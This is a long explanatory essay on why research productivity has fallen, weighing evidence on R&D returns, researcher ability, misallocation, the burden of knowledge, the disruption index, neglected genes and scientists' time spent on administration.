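*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, relates manufacturing companies' TFP to their spending on research and development from 1976 to 2018. Over that period, both the percentage gain in TFP from a given percentage increase in research and the return on the last dollar spent rose sharply. If companies had been running out of good ideas, the return on an extra dollar of research should have fallen.

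The working paper reconciles this with weak national growth by inferring that research results now go out of date faster. Economists usually assume that a company keeps adding research until the last dollar only just covers its cost, which includes the loss in value of the resulting knowledge over time. If that dollar earns 30 cents a year and investors require 10 cents, the company is behaving as if its knowledge loses about a fifth of its value every year. Persistently high returns therefore suggest short-lived results. The paper also found evidence that rivalry had risen sharply, with one company's advance making another's technology obsolete.

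When companies put more of their research into replacing each other's recent products, each company can succeed at research while the economy gains little. Suppose a toolmaker spends $10 million developing a better drill and takes most of its sales from a competitor, whose two-year-old drill also cost $10 million to develop. Both projects worked, but the second gives customers only the improvement over the first. Research productivity across the economy falls because more of the effort goes into replacing recent work. Depletion of ideas is a different mechanism, but it also raises the cost of lasting progress.

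There are two reasons to be cautious about how much to conclude from the result. Fort and colleagues found that manufacturers received only about 30% of American patents in the 2010s. Studies of this kind also commonly calculate TFP from sales, so a company that wins customers or raises its prices can appear to have become more efficient when it hasn't.

### Less able researchers

The number of researchers may have grown faster than the supply of people who are good at research. The share of American workers in research has roughly tripled since 1960. If the most able people were already researchers, the newcomers lowered the average ability.

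Bloom and colleagues' adjustment for skilled wages misses a fall in researchers' average ability if the average graduate became less able too. Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, think this is what happened. They estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. The estimate stayed within a few percentage points when they redrew their sample a thousand times.

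Nobody recorded researchers' ability in 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. They use a Roy model, in which each person has one level of ability for research and another for other work, and chooses whichever offers more. They rely mainly on two patterns in the data. The spread of researchers' earnings has widened since 1960, as it would if weaker candidates had joined strong ones. And in a survey that followed graduates from 2010 to 2015, those who left research earned about 5% less than those who stayed. People on the margin of choosing research therefore seem to be weaker at it than other researchers.

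Almost all of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college education. Ekerdt and Wu found that the share of graduates who go into research has fallen, which by itself slightly raised researchers' average ability.

Some evidence that doesn't depend on pay supports them. Scientists and engineers had lower and more varied aptitude scores in a national survey of young people begun in 1997 than in a similar survey begun in 1979, while other workers showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s drew over 40% fewer citations for their early patents than inventors who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for grant year. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the later inventors may simply have had less experience when they began.

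If average ability halved, counting researchers overstates useful research effort in 2021 by a factor of two. Ekerdt and Wu conclude that research productivity, adjusted for ability, fell by half as much as others have reported. They also regard the part of the decline caused by falling ability as temporary. Average ability stops falling once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce, whereas a positive β keeps making progress harder as long as technology advances.

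The November 2024 version of their paper estimates a slightly smaller fall in ability, 49%. In that version, this distinction made predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, adding half a percentage point a year. In their model long-run growth is population growth divided by β, so β must be about 46% smaller than the usual estimate. Reducing Jones's figure of 3 by that much gives about 1.6. On that estimate ideas still get harder to find, and faster than they would if absolute gains were constant.

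Ekerdt and Wu show that their estimate of ability is most sensitive to the growth in earnings differences among researchers and other graduates. American pay became more unequal in these decades for many reasons, including technology that multiplied what the best-paid could earn. To the extent that such forces widened the gaps, ability fell by less than half. The estimated fall is also somewhat smaller, between 32% and 38% from 1970 to 2021, when they account for immigration, which brought many researchers into the country.

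Bloom and colleagues got nearly the same results when they checked them using GDP per person, a measure that doesn't depend on which graduates choose research. That is another reason to suspect that half is too much.

### Research money in the wrong companies

Research productivity can also fall if money flows to companies that use it badly. Critics of the chip figures suspected this of Intel, which dominates spending in the industry. Nintil points out that Intel's research budget rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015 and its rival AMD's only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors improved far more in the following years. Perhaps Intel had become worse at research, and chips were no harder to improve than before.

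To test this, the blog left out Intel and counted only TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for AMD and others, and the suppliers of chip-making equipment. Their combined spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 8-fold when divided by skilled wages, while Moore's law continued at roughly the same pace. The blog's author, who had set out to find fault with the result, concluded that no plausible choice of companies would make research productivity constant.

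Lehr (2025), in *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?*, measured the returns on research at listed American companies across all kinds of industry and found large differences that persisted for years. If the last research dollar earns 30 cents a year at one company and 10 cents at another, moving a dollar from the second to the first gains 20 cents a year. He estimates from these gaps that misallocation lowered productivity growth by 18% between 1975 and 2014. Misallocation also grew worse, and he attributes a quarter of the slowdown in growth to that worsening.

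Among studies of company data, Lehr's comes closest to supporting the view that good opportunities are being missed, since it implies that better uses for research money existed and went unfunded. But part of the gap in returns may be a reward for risk or a result of market power. Even if the whole gap reflects misallocation, ending it would raise growth by only about 22%. With research productivity halving every 13 years, as it has in the American economy, that would make up for less than four years of decline.

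### How much of the decline remains

The table applies each objection separately to the 41-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured for the American economy between the 1930s and the 2000s. The assumptions favour the critics. For example, all of the loss in researchers' ability is counted, and companies in the 1930s are assumed to have allocated their research perfectly.

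| Adjustment | Remaining fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| None | 41-fold |
| Misallocation between companies removed | about 34-fold |
| TFP growth held at its 1930s rate, as if markets caused all the slowdown | about 23-fold |
| Researchers' average ability halved since 1960 | about 19-fold |
| Absolute gains counted instead of percentages | about 14-fold |

Rivalry is left out because the Census Bureau working paper's summary has no figure that converts to this measure. Misallocation should not be counted separately because it is one of the causes of slower growth. Adjusting for slower growth and lower ability leaves a fall of about 11-fold in percentage terms. If gains are also measured in absolute terms, the fall is about 4-fold, or roughly 2% a year.

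The patent evidence could cast doubt on more of the measured decline. If patents measure ideas well, companies have become little or no worse at finding ideas since 1977, and most of the measured decline since then must have another cause. But this evidence doesn't cover the decades before 1977, when research effort was already growing much faster than TFP. It is also hard to reconcile with drug research, where approvals per unit of effort fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007.

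## Why might discovery become harder as knowledge grows?

Even with the critics' main adjustments combined, American research productivity fell about fourfold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Part of the decline may have happened because good ideas become rarer as people find them, or because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Scarcity would hold back any researcher, but how much the extra learning slows research depends on human limits such as the length of a career.

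### Only a record counts

Between the 1950s and the 1990s, research employment in the United States grew sixfold while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly flat. To explain this, Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modeled research as a search in which researchers try new ways of making a product, each with an efficiency drawn at random from a range. An attempt is useful only if it beats the best technique so far.

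In the simplest case, discovery becomes harder because each new result has more earlier results to beat. Suppose a laboratory tests glues for strength, and no test gives any hint about the next. After n tests, the chance that the next glue is the strongest so far is 1/(n+1), because each of the n+1 glues is equally likely to be the strongest. The tenth glue has a one-in-ten chance of setting a record, and the thousandth has a one-in-a-thousand chance. This holds for any range of strengths, as long as the range stays the same and no two glues tie.

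Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. That comes to about 2.9 records after 10 tests, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000, so each tenfold increase in testing adds only about 2.3 records. To keep setting records at a steady rate, the laboratory has to raise its total number of tests by the same percentage every year. A sixfold increase over forty years is about 4.5% a year. If total attempts grow at that rate, the average product gets a new best technique about every 22 years, and an economy with 10,000 products gets a constant flow of about 450 a year from exponentially growing research effort.

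How much each record adds depends on how the possibilities are distributed. If glues have a maximum strength, records get closer to it and the gains shrink toward zero. To get steady percentage growth, Kortum had to assume a Pareto distribution, which has a long upper tail like the distribution of wealth. The share of millionaires who have at least $2 million is about the same as the share of people with at least $10 million who have at least $20 million. Likewise, the average percentage by which a new record beats the old one doesn't depend on how high the old one was.

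In the simple model, β, the exponent in the idea production function, measures how quickly the upper tail thins out. When β is 3, doubling the level of technology cuts the share of attempts that beat it to an eighth. But the model cannot be literally true of chips, because at a β of 0.2 the typical record would be 32 times as good as the last one, whereas chip-makers advanced by many small steps that built on earlier ones. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* allows past research to improve later attempts, but only within limits. If it helped too much, patents per researcher would not have fallen.

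Kortum designed the model to reproduce the American trends, so its fit to them is weak evidence that it is right. One of those trends has also changed. Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar rose by about half after 1977, whereas the kind of search Kortum modeled should have made them fall. Broader patent law may explain some of the rise.

The range of possibilities may also expand. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) compares ideas to oil. People have feared since the middle of the twentieth century that oil production was about to peak, but better technology and higher prices kept bringing new reserves within reach. The essay also notes that a musical genre can run out of original work without music as a whole running out. In Kortum's terms, a new field opens a new range, and the count of attempts restarts from zero. New fields could keep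 research productive if they opened fast enough, but the fall in the national totals suggests that they have not.

### The burden of knowledge

A newcomer has to learn some of what earlier researchers found before adding to it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. He argues that as knowledge accumulates, inventors can study for longer or learn a narrower field, and that narrow specialists then need larger teams.

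Jones worked out the ages of 55,000 inventors and traced their patents. Over time, inventors became older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in large teams. These trends held across a wide range of technologies and research settings. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) found a similar delay among Nobel prize winners and great inventors, who now do their best work later in life than they did a century ago. They have become much less productive when young, a decline closely related to the age at which they finish a PhD, and they do not make up for it after middle age.

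Late starts alone cannot explain much of the fall in research productivity. Someone who begins at 30 instead of 25 and works until 65 loses an eighth of a career. Even if those five years would have been twice as productive as the rest, the loss is less than a quarter. Specialisation could matter more. If a problem that one person could once solve now takes four specialists, the effort behind each result has quadrupled. But the growth of teams doesn't show that each result needed the extra people, since cheaper travel and communication would also have encouraged collaboration.

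Knowledge doesn't always accumulate, because a simpler theory sometimes replaces a more complicated one. Astronomers once had to master a system of circles upon circles to predict where a planet would appear. After Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses in the seventeenth century, students could skip most of that system. Researchers also avoid a lot of learning by buying tools, as when a biologist uses an electron microscope without being able to build one.

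Institutions may also make scientists wait. In *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?*, Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023) found that the average age of American chemistry faculty rose over fifty years mainly because universities hired more slowly and professors retired later. A shortage of posts could delay a first discovery just as longer study would. This explanation is weaker for the inventors, though, because most patents come from companies and the same trends appeared in different research settings.

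### Is science becoming less disruptive?

If good ideas are running out, a growing share of new papers should refine old work instead of replacing it. The disruption index, or CD index, is an attempt to measure this from citations. It rests on the assumption that when a paper replaces earlier work, later authors cite the paper and stop citing the earlier work.

To calculate the index for a paper, researchers sort later papers, usually those from the next five years, into groups. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. Then:

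disruption index = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

Suppose eight later papers cite a paper but none of its references, two cite it along with one of its references, and ten cite only its references. The index is (8 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.3. If two cited the paper alone and eight cited it along with one of its references, the index would be −0.3. It ranges from −1 to 1.

In a 2023 *Nature* study, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The University of Minnesota reported their conclusion under the headline *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive*. According to Science Media Centre Spain (2023), the share of disruptive work had fallen, but the absolute amount had stayed constant. This pattern would fit Kortum's search model, in which a growing number of attempts yields a steady flow of records. It would also appear if careers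 came to depend on publishing and scientists responded by writing more routine papers.

A paper with no recorded references has no B or R, so it scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that a fault in plotting software had left 972,161 papers with a score of 1 out of a chart in the 2023 study, although the averages included them. In a similar open database, 97% of the papers with that score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up the originals of 100 of these papers, and 93% did list references. Such entries became rarer over time, and when the researchers removed them, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. In their view, the average fell mostly because reference records became more complete.

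Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' database was at fault. About a fifth of the entries they could check were not research. These included editorials, obituaries and the Captain Underpants children's books, which cite nothing. Such material fell from 40% to 8% of entries between 1945 and 2010, which would explain why papers without references became rarer. The database behind the 2023 study contained 48 of the critics' 100 papers and had the references for 45 of them.

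Park and colleagues then used the critics' own database, left out every paper without references, and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points. In their original data, with an adjustment the critics had proposed, the index for papers fell by 0.082, nearly the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). These results make it unlikely that missing references explain the whole decline. But most papers score so close to zero that adding 0.082 would lift a middle-ranked paper to the 93rd percentile. Modest changes in how scientists cite could therefore also change a paper's rank a lot.

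Citing habits are the main reason to doubt that the disruption index measures ideas. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) note that a paper with only three later citations scores 0.33 if two of the citing papers cite none of its references. When they ranked countries by the share of papers with a positive score, Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. Scientists in small or poorly funded systems may cite local work instead of the standard international references, and the index would count this as disruption. The decline in the index may well be real, but it is weak evidence that ideas have become harder to find.

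### Do ageing scientists slow discovery?

In May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published a study in *Science* of 12.5 million scientists who had published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes how they measured age from a scientist's first publication and tracked two kinds of creativity. Novelty, meaning new combinations of existing work, rose over a career, while disruption fell. Among the 64,385 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years, the chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive tenth fell sharply with age in every field.

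The study also found that the average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by about a month with each year of their career. The paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared two years before their own first publication (University of Pittsburgh, 2026). Cui and colleagues compared early drafts with published versions and found that older scientists push younger ones towards older references, both within research groups and as reviewers.

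Their evidence on retirement is less convincing. The United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994, and Cui and colleagues concluded that this caused American scientists to cite older work than British ones did. Larrègue and Gingras note that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. The average age of references had been rising in both countries long before 1994. In another large database, it was 10 years for American papers and 9.9 for British ones from 1995 to 2024.

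Older scientists' disruptive papers may also last longer. *Senior Scientists' Disruptive Results "Last Longer"* (Wang, 2026) reports a study of about 206,000 researchers with careers of more than 40 years. They became less likely to write highly disruptive papers as they aged, but their chance of writing one that later work did not displace rose from about 1% at the start of their careers to 2.2% after 40 years. Fame may keep senior scientists' papers in circulation, and a young scientist with a bold idea may invite a senior colleague to be a co-author, so authorship may not show who had the idea.

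These results all come from citations, so they are better evidence that scientists read older work as they age than that their discoveries get worse. If ageing does slow discovery, the cause lies in careers and institutions, and it would not limit younger or more open-minded researchers.

### Which limits would bind a machine?

A program that had read the whole scientific literature would escape most of the burden of knowledge. People have to train each new scientist from the beginning, but they can copy a program that has already learned. One copy could combine chemistry with statistics without a team. The fall in researchers' average ability that Ekerdt and Wu estimate would not affect it either. It would still lack knowledge that scientists never wrote down, such as how to keep an unreliable instrument working.

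Scientists already use AI mostly to ease this burden. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Two of the study's three authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the third is a paid contractor there, but this finding concerns only what scientists ask the program to do.

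It is less clear whether a machine would share older scientists' attachment to familiar ideas, because it learns from a literature that concentrates on popular questions. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes a study of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI became research leaders 1.4 years earlier than those who did not and published about three times as many papers, but AI adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.63%. Some of the scientists' advantage may arise because ambitious scientists adopt AI sooner. The narrowing matters more here, since many copies of one program could all work on the same questions.

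Kortum's limit would apply to machines as well as people. Ten times as many tests would still yield only about 2.3 more records for each product, however fast a machine ran them. The way around this limit is to choose better candidates to test. If a program could predict from existing data which 100 of 10,000 glues were likely to be strong, the laboratory could skip the other 9,900. But testing the most promising candidates first leaves a worse pool than a random selection would, so the next round is harder. In drug research, better predictions about which projects to pursue accompanied only a modest recovery after 2010.

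## Is research attention spread sensibly over the open questions?

Like the laboratory with its 10,000 glues, scientists as a group have to choose which possibilities to pursue, but nobody coordinates the choice. Human genetics is a good place to check how well they choose, because biologists have a nearly complete list of the 20,000 or so genes that carry instructions for making proteins and can count the papers on each.

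### Old favourites

Aled Edwards and colleagues argued in *Too many roads not taken* (*Nature*, 2011) that biologists were making little use of this list. According to the news service BioWorld, they found that more than 75% of research on human proteins still concerned the 10% that scientists knew about before mapping the genome. A companion paper, *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011), counted papers on the 518 human kinases, which switch other proteins on or off and are common targets for cancer drugs. The 50 most popular kinases accounted for 84% of the papers published up to 2002, when biologists completed the list of kinases. The same 50 accounted for 74% in 2009, while the 300 least popular shared 5%.

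*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that research across the genome is concentrated on genes that were studied early. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. About 27% of genes had never been the main subject of a paper. At the recent pace, biologists would need at least another five decades to study every gene adequately.

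### Does attention follow importance?

Concentrating research on a few genes may be sensible if those genes matter most. Stoeger and colleagues therefore looked for signs of a gene's importance that don't depend on its popularity. One is that damaging mutations in the gene are unusually rare in the population, presumably because they harm the people who carry them. The other is a link to a disease or trait in genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people to find variants that tend to accompany it. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show these signs, but they received 13 times as much attention. They concluded that a disproportionate amount of effort goes to genes that are already well studied.

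That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the best division of effort need not be proportional to importance. Suppose that what researchers learn about a gene rises with the square root of the effort they spend on it, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. To maximize the total value of what they learn, they should give a gene that is 3.6 times as important about 13 times the effort, since 3.6 squared is about 13. The ideal gap would be wider if researchers duplicated less of each other's work, and narrower if they duplicated more. A 13-fold gap in attention could therefore be about right.

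Stoeger and colleagues collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and how much of its product cells contain. A statistical model using only these features ranked genes by their number of papers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model using just 15 of the features did nearly as well. Adding the number of papers on the corresponding genes in mice, flies and other laboratory species raised the correlation to 0.87.

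They also tried to predict how the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had divided its money among genes. Predictions based on gene features and the dates when biologists first reported the corresponding genes in other species had a correlation of 0.70 with actual funding. Predictions based on known links between genes and diseases reached only 0.43, and adding those links to the first model raised its correlation only to 0.73. Biologists discover such links partly by studying a gene, so even 0.43 probably overstates how closely funding followed disease links. Some of the gene features, including sensitivity to mutation, reflect importance, but most made a gene easier to find and work with using older methods. Funding seems to have followed ease of study more closely than medical need.

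### Tools and who pays for them

Convenience can be a good reason to choose a gene. If nobody can switch a protein on or off, it may be expensive to study, and leaving it alone is then not neglect. Isserlin and colleagues examined this using the 48 nuclear receptors, proteins that respond to hormones and similar molecules. Scientists discovered about 30 of them in the mid-1990s, without knowing what they did. Drug companies then tried to make a chemical probe (a compound that activates or blocks the protein) for every one, and succeeded with some.

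By 2009, all of the 19 most-cited receptors had a good, commercially available probe, compared with 2 of the other 29. Papers on a receptor tended to multiply after its probe came out. Few ion channels, another family of proteins, had selective probes, and researchers mostly studied the channels linked to disease. Isserlin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the probes caused the extra research. A receptor that is easy to target with a drug may also do more in the body, which could explain both its probe and its popularity.

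If tools do steer attention, much of the neglect is a problem of who pays for the tools. The first laboratory to study an obscure protein bears the cost of making antibodies and probes, and every later laboratory benefits. Edwards told The Scientist that funders justify making a tool by the protein's importance, which nobody can establish without the tool, and he called this "a circular argument". BioCentury's *Funding forgotten proteins* (2014) describes an NIH programme meant to solve this problem by paying for exploratory work on understudied proteins of the kinds that drugs can act on.

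But missing tools cannot be the whole explanation. Stoeger and colleagues found that researchers already had experimental data to start from for 83% of the genes that had never had their own paper, and a quarter of those genes had at least three different kinds of data. Even the NIH grants meant for exploratory or innovative research reproduced the usual imbalance, in which 5% of genes account for half of the publications.

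### Where the neglected genes drop out

Researchers can now test nearly every gene at once, but their papers mostly highlight genes that are already well studied. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 studies that had measured the activity of genes under different conditions. Together these studies found significant changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts named only 161, which were much better studied than average. Later papers that cited these studies also concentrated on popular genes.

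But 18,295 genes, about nine-tenths of all protein-coding genes, qualify as hits in such experiments, so being a hit means little. Genome-wide association studies are more selective. Richardson and colleagues counted 1,043 hit genes across 450 of these studies, and titles and abstracts named 413 of them (40%). The share may be higher partly because these genes were already better studied, but it also suggests that researchers follow up more of their hits when a hit is stronger evidence.

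Scientists often avoid obscure genes because they fear that nobody will cite the results. Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001 papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones. But laboratories probably devote a whole paper to an obscure gene only when the result is striking, so this doesn't show that a randomly chosen one would be worth studying. To learn more, Richardson and colleagues suggest a controlled trial in which published abstracts name randomly chosen genes from among those an experiment flagged.

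Some neglected genes did turn out to matter. Few papers had dealt with the kinase BRAF by 2002, when researchers reported that it was mutated in human cancers. By 2009 it was one of the three kinases whose share of papers had risen most, and a drug against its mutated form reached melanoma patients in 2011. C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, yet nobody followed it up until researchers found that it helps hold together the cells that line the gut. *Looking Under the Lamppost* (Sueca-Comes, Rusu and colleagues) recounts a 2009 finding that many little-studied kinases drive cancers, and that the number of papers on a kinase was unrelated to its role in the disease.

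Cases like BRAF have the same hindsight problem as the 10,000 compounds, because they leave out the obscure genes that researchers followed up without result. C1orf106 is better evidence, because its genetic link to the disease was on record beforehand.

Richardson's team tried to find a neglected gene themselves. Using an early version of software they had built to do this, they picked out Sfpq, which nobody had studied in connection with ageing. It led them to the idea that long genes become less active as animals grow old, and they published supporting evidence in December 2022. Two other groups had published the same finding by March 2023. Although the gene was obscure, at least three teams had reached the question by different routes, so the finding would have been published at about the same time without Richardson's team.

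Drug trials follow a similar pattern to the papers. *The clinical trials puzzle* reports that, in a model matched to actual trials, companies test only about 21 new protein targets a year on average, and one protein has been the target of 175 drugs, 17% of the total. Companies have some reason to reuse targets, because one that has already yielded a safe drug is a better bet than an unknown one. But *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found the same habit in an emergency, when early work on the disease passed over human genes that genome-wide data had flagged unless scientists had already studied them more than others. That was only months into the pandemic, before most follow-up work could have appeared.

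### Choosing experiments more efficiently

Most research questions concern relationships, such as whether a given compound affects a given protein. *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Andrey Rzhetsky, Jacob Foster and colleagues, 2015) estimated how efficiently scientists search for these relationships. It used a network of molecules in which a line joins two molecules once a paper or patent reports a connection between them. The paper treats an experiment as an attempt to add a line. It measures a molecule's importance by the number of lines it already has, and the difficulty of linking two molecules by the distance between them in the network.

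"Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery" uses 30 years of papers and patents to infer how biomedical researchers choose what to study. Researchers mostly study molecules that already have many known connections, and their choices became more conservative over time. The paper then simulates thousands of other strategies on a sample of the network of these connections. The researchers' actual strategy worked well while little was known, but in a mature network, strategies that took more risks found new connections with much less effort. Publishing failed experiments would also have sped up the search, because others could then avoid repeating them.

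The result is only limited evidence that researchers are neglecting good opportunities. The simulation gives every connection equal weight, so a link between two obscure compounds counts as much as one that leads to a medicine. Researchers who stay near important molecules may find fewer connections but more useful ones. The cautious strategy also suits individual careers, which depend on a steady output of papers, so it is likely to persist even where it serves science badly.

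### Crowded fields and late recognition

Adding researchers to a field does not necessarily spread attention over more questions. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. As a field grows, its most-cited papers take a larger share of citations and keep their rankings for longer. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. New papers in larger fields are also less likely to become highly cited, and they score lower on disruption. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers rely on well-known ones, so a promising new idea can't build up attention gradually.

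If they are right, adding researchers to a large field brings less progress than adding them to a small one, and λ falls as fields become crowded. But citations don't measure progress directly. Researchers in a large field may cite the same few classics as a courtesy or because everyone uses the same methods, while learning a lot from newer work. Large fields also tend to be older, and their best ideas may be harder to displace, as the depletion picture would predict.

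Another way to look for missed opportunities is to find papers that scientists ignored for years and then took up. Qing Ke, Emilio Ferrara and colleagues searched 22 million papers for them in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015). They scored each paper by drawing a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year. For each year in between, they divided the gap between the line and the actual citations by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, and then added up the results. A paper whose citations rise in a straight line scores 0, and one that nobody cites for ten years before it gets ten citations in a single year scores 45.

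Ke and colleagues found no sharp boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, because recognition can be delayed to any degree. Many of the most extreme sleeping beauties were eventually recognized in a different discipline from the one in which they were published. This suggests that some useful results go unnoticed by people in other fields who would benefit from them.

However, most of the famous papers that were recognized late had to wait for another advance. William Hummers and Richard Offeman described a way to make graphite oxide in 1958, but their paper became widely cited only after physicists isolated graphene in 2004 and wanted ways to produce it. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis became far more useful once computers could do the arithmetic. Ignoring either paper in 1970 did not mean missing a cheap opportunity. A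 search for papers recognized late also cannot find valuable ones that are still overlooked, and those matter most for judging how much good research is neglected.

### Who gets the money and the time

Even if scientists chose their questions perfectly, the wrong scientists might have the resources. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, estimated how much this reduces research output at American universities. Because nobody can observe a unit of knowledge, they inferred professors' productivity from what the professors would pay for the means to do research.

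In a survey, professors at about 150 large research institutions gave the lowest salary at which they would accept each of several hypothetical offers from their university, such as an extra $250,000 or $1 million in guaranteed research funding over five years, or freedom from all administrative duties. The median professor would give up about 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

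Suppose two professors have the same salary, grants and working hours, and one would give up $20,000 for a grant while the other would give up $5,000. If both care equally about results, the first must expect to achieve more with the money. Real professors differ in their circumstances and tastes, so Bertolotti and colleagues built a model that allows for how much each values salary, free time and research. In the model, each professor's output is:

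output = productivity × funding^γ × research time^(1−γ)

The exponent γ is the weight of funding relative to time. It tends to be high in chemistry and engineering and low in the social sciences. Doubling both funding and time doubles output. Within a broad field, the professor at the 90th percentile was an estimated 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th, or 29 times after adjusting for narrower fields and other differences.

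Bertolotti and colleagues then searched for the division of guaranteed funding and duties that would maximise total output, keeping the total budget of each of five broad fields fixed and letting professors adjust their hours in response. This division would raise output by about 160%. Nearly all of the gain came from moving money, since moving duties alone raised output by only about 1%.

They calculate that getting the same 160% gain in output without reallocating would require total research funding to rise by about 40%, or roughly $14 billion a year. Spreading that increase evenly over everyone's budget could not produce the gain in this model. They instead roughly triple each professor's guaranteed funding, which gives the most to those who already have large guarantees. Professors also spend less time writing grant proposals and about 25% more time on research.

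The method's weak point is its reliance on what professors believe about themselves. If two equally able professors differ only in confidence, the model reallocates money to the more confident one and counts a gain that would not occur. Careless answers to hypothetical questions would also produce false gains. Only 3.3% of the professors who received the survey completed it, although respondents closely resembled the others in grants and publications. Professors with higher estimated productivity do publish more and receive more citations, so the estimates reflect more than confidence. Bertolotti and colleagues describe their figures as plausible upper bounds.

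The current system already favours professors who are productive according to the model, and in an earlier version of the paper Bertolotti and colleagues called science "moderately efficient". The remaining errors would be hard to correct. Women had about $10,000 a year less research funding than is ideal under the model, and professors with strong publication records had somewhat more than is ideal, but such visible characteristics explained very little of the gap between actual and ideal funding, so a funder would need a new way to identify underfunded talent. Even the full 160% gain would come only once. If research productivity in universities halves every 13 years, as it has in the American economy, the gain would offset about 18 years of decline.

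## How much of scientists' time goes to research?

The median professor in Bertolotti and colleagues' survey would give up $68 to avoid an hour of administration, and American scientists with federal grants report spending many hours on it. If paperwork has crowded out research, research productivity could have fallen without ideas becoming any harder to find, because the same salary would now buy fewer hours of research. But for this to explain the decline, the share of scientists' time spent on research must have fallen a long way, since a share that was always low would not lower productivity over time.

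### What the surveys asked

The best-known figures come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of American federal agencies and universities that tries to reduce grant paperwork. It has surveyed the scientists who lead federally funded projects three times. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) describes the first survey, from 2005. The partnership invited 23,325 full-time faculty members with active grants, and 6,081 (26%) gave valid answers. They said that 58% of their working time went to research, including 14% spent mentoring students and junior researchers. They estimated that administration took up 42% of the time they devoted to their federal projects.

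The partnership repeated the survey in 2012, inviting 53,428 project leaders, and the response rate was again 26%. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) analysed 13,453 answers, leaving out postdoctoral and part-time staff. Project leaders divided their time on federal projects as follows.

| Activity | Share of time on federal projects |
|---|---|
| Active research, including reading, experiments, analysis and writing papers | 57.7% |
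| Writing proposals and preparing budgets | 15.4% |
| Administration after the award, such as buying equipment, managing staff and following regulations | 13.6% |
| Progress reports and final reports | 7.6% |
| Administration before the award, such as applying for approvals | 5.7% |

For the third survey, in 2018, *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) puts the share lost to requirements at 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week. The slides give no response rate.

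These percentages are often misread as shares of the working week. In 2012, project leaders spent about half their working time on research of any kind, and almost three-quarters of that on federal projects. Multiplying the averages gives about 21% of working time for active research on federal projects and at most another 14% for other research, or a little over a third in total. Inside Iowa State's *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent* (2019) gives a similar figure. Tenured and tenure-track faculty reported spending 21.6 hours of a 54.8-hour week on research, scholarship and creative work.

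These figures are all people's own estimates. Scientists who resent paperwork also have more reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share of time spent on administration is probably somewhat lower. This bias matters less for the trend if it stayed about the same from one survey to the next.

### A low share and a small fall

Between 2005 and 2018, administration's share of project time rose from 42.3% to 44.3%. Masucci notes that the increase is statistically significant, but with samples this large even a trivial change would be. The share left for research fell from 57.7% to 55.7%, a relative drop of less than 4% in 13 years, which is about how long American research productivity takes to halve.

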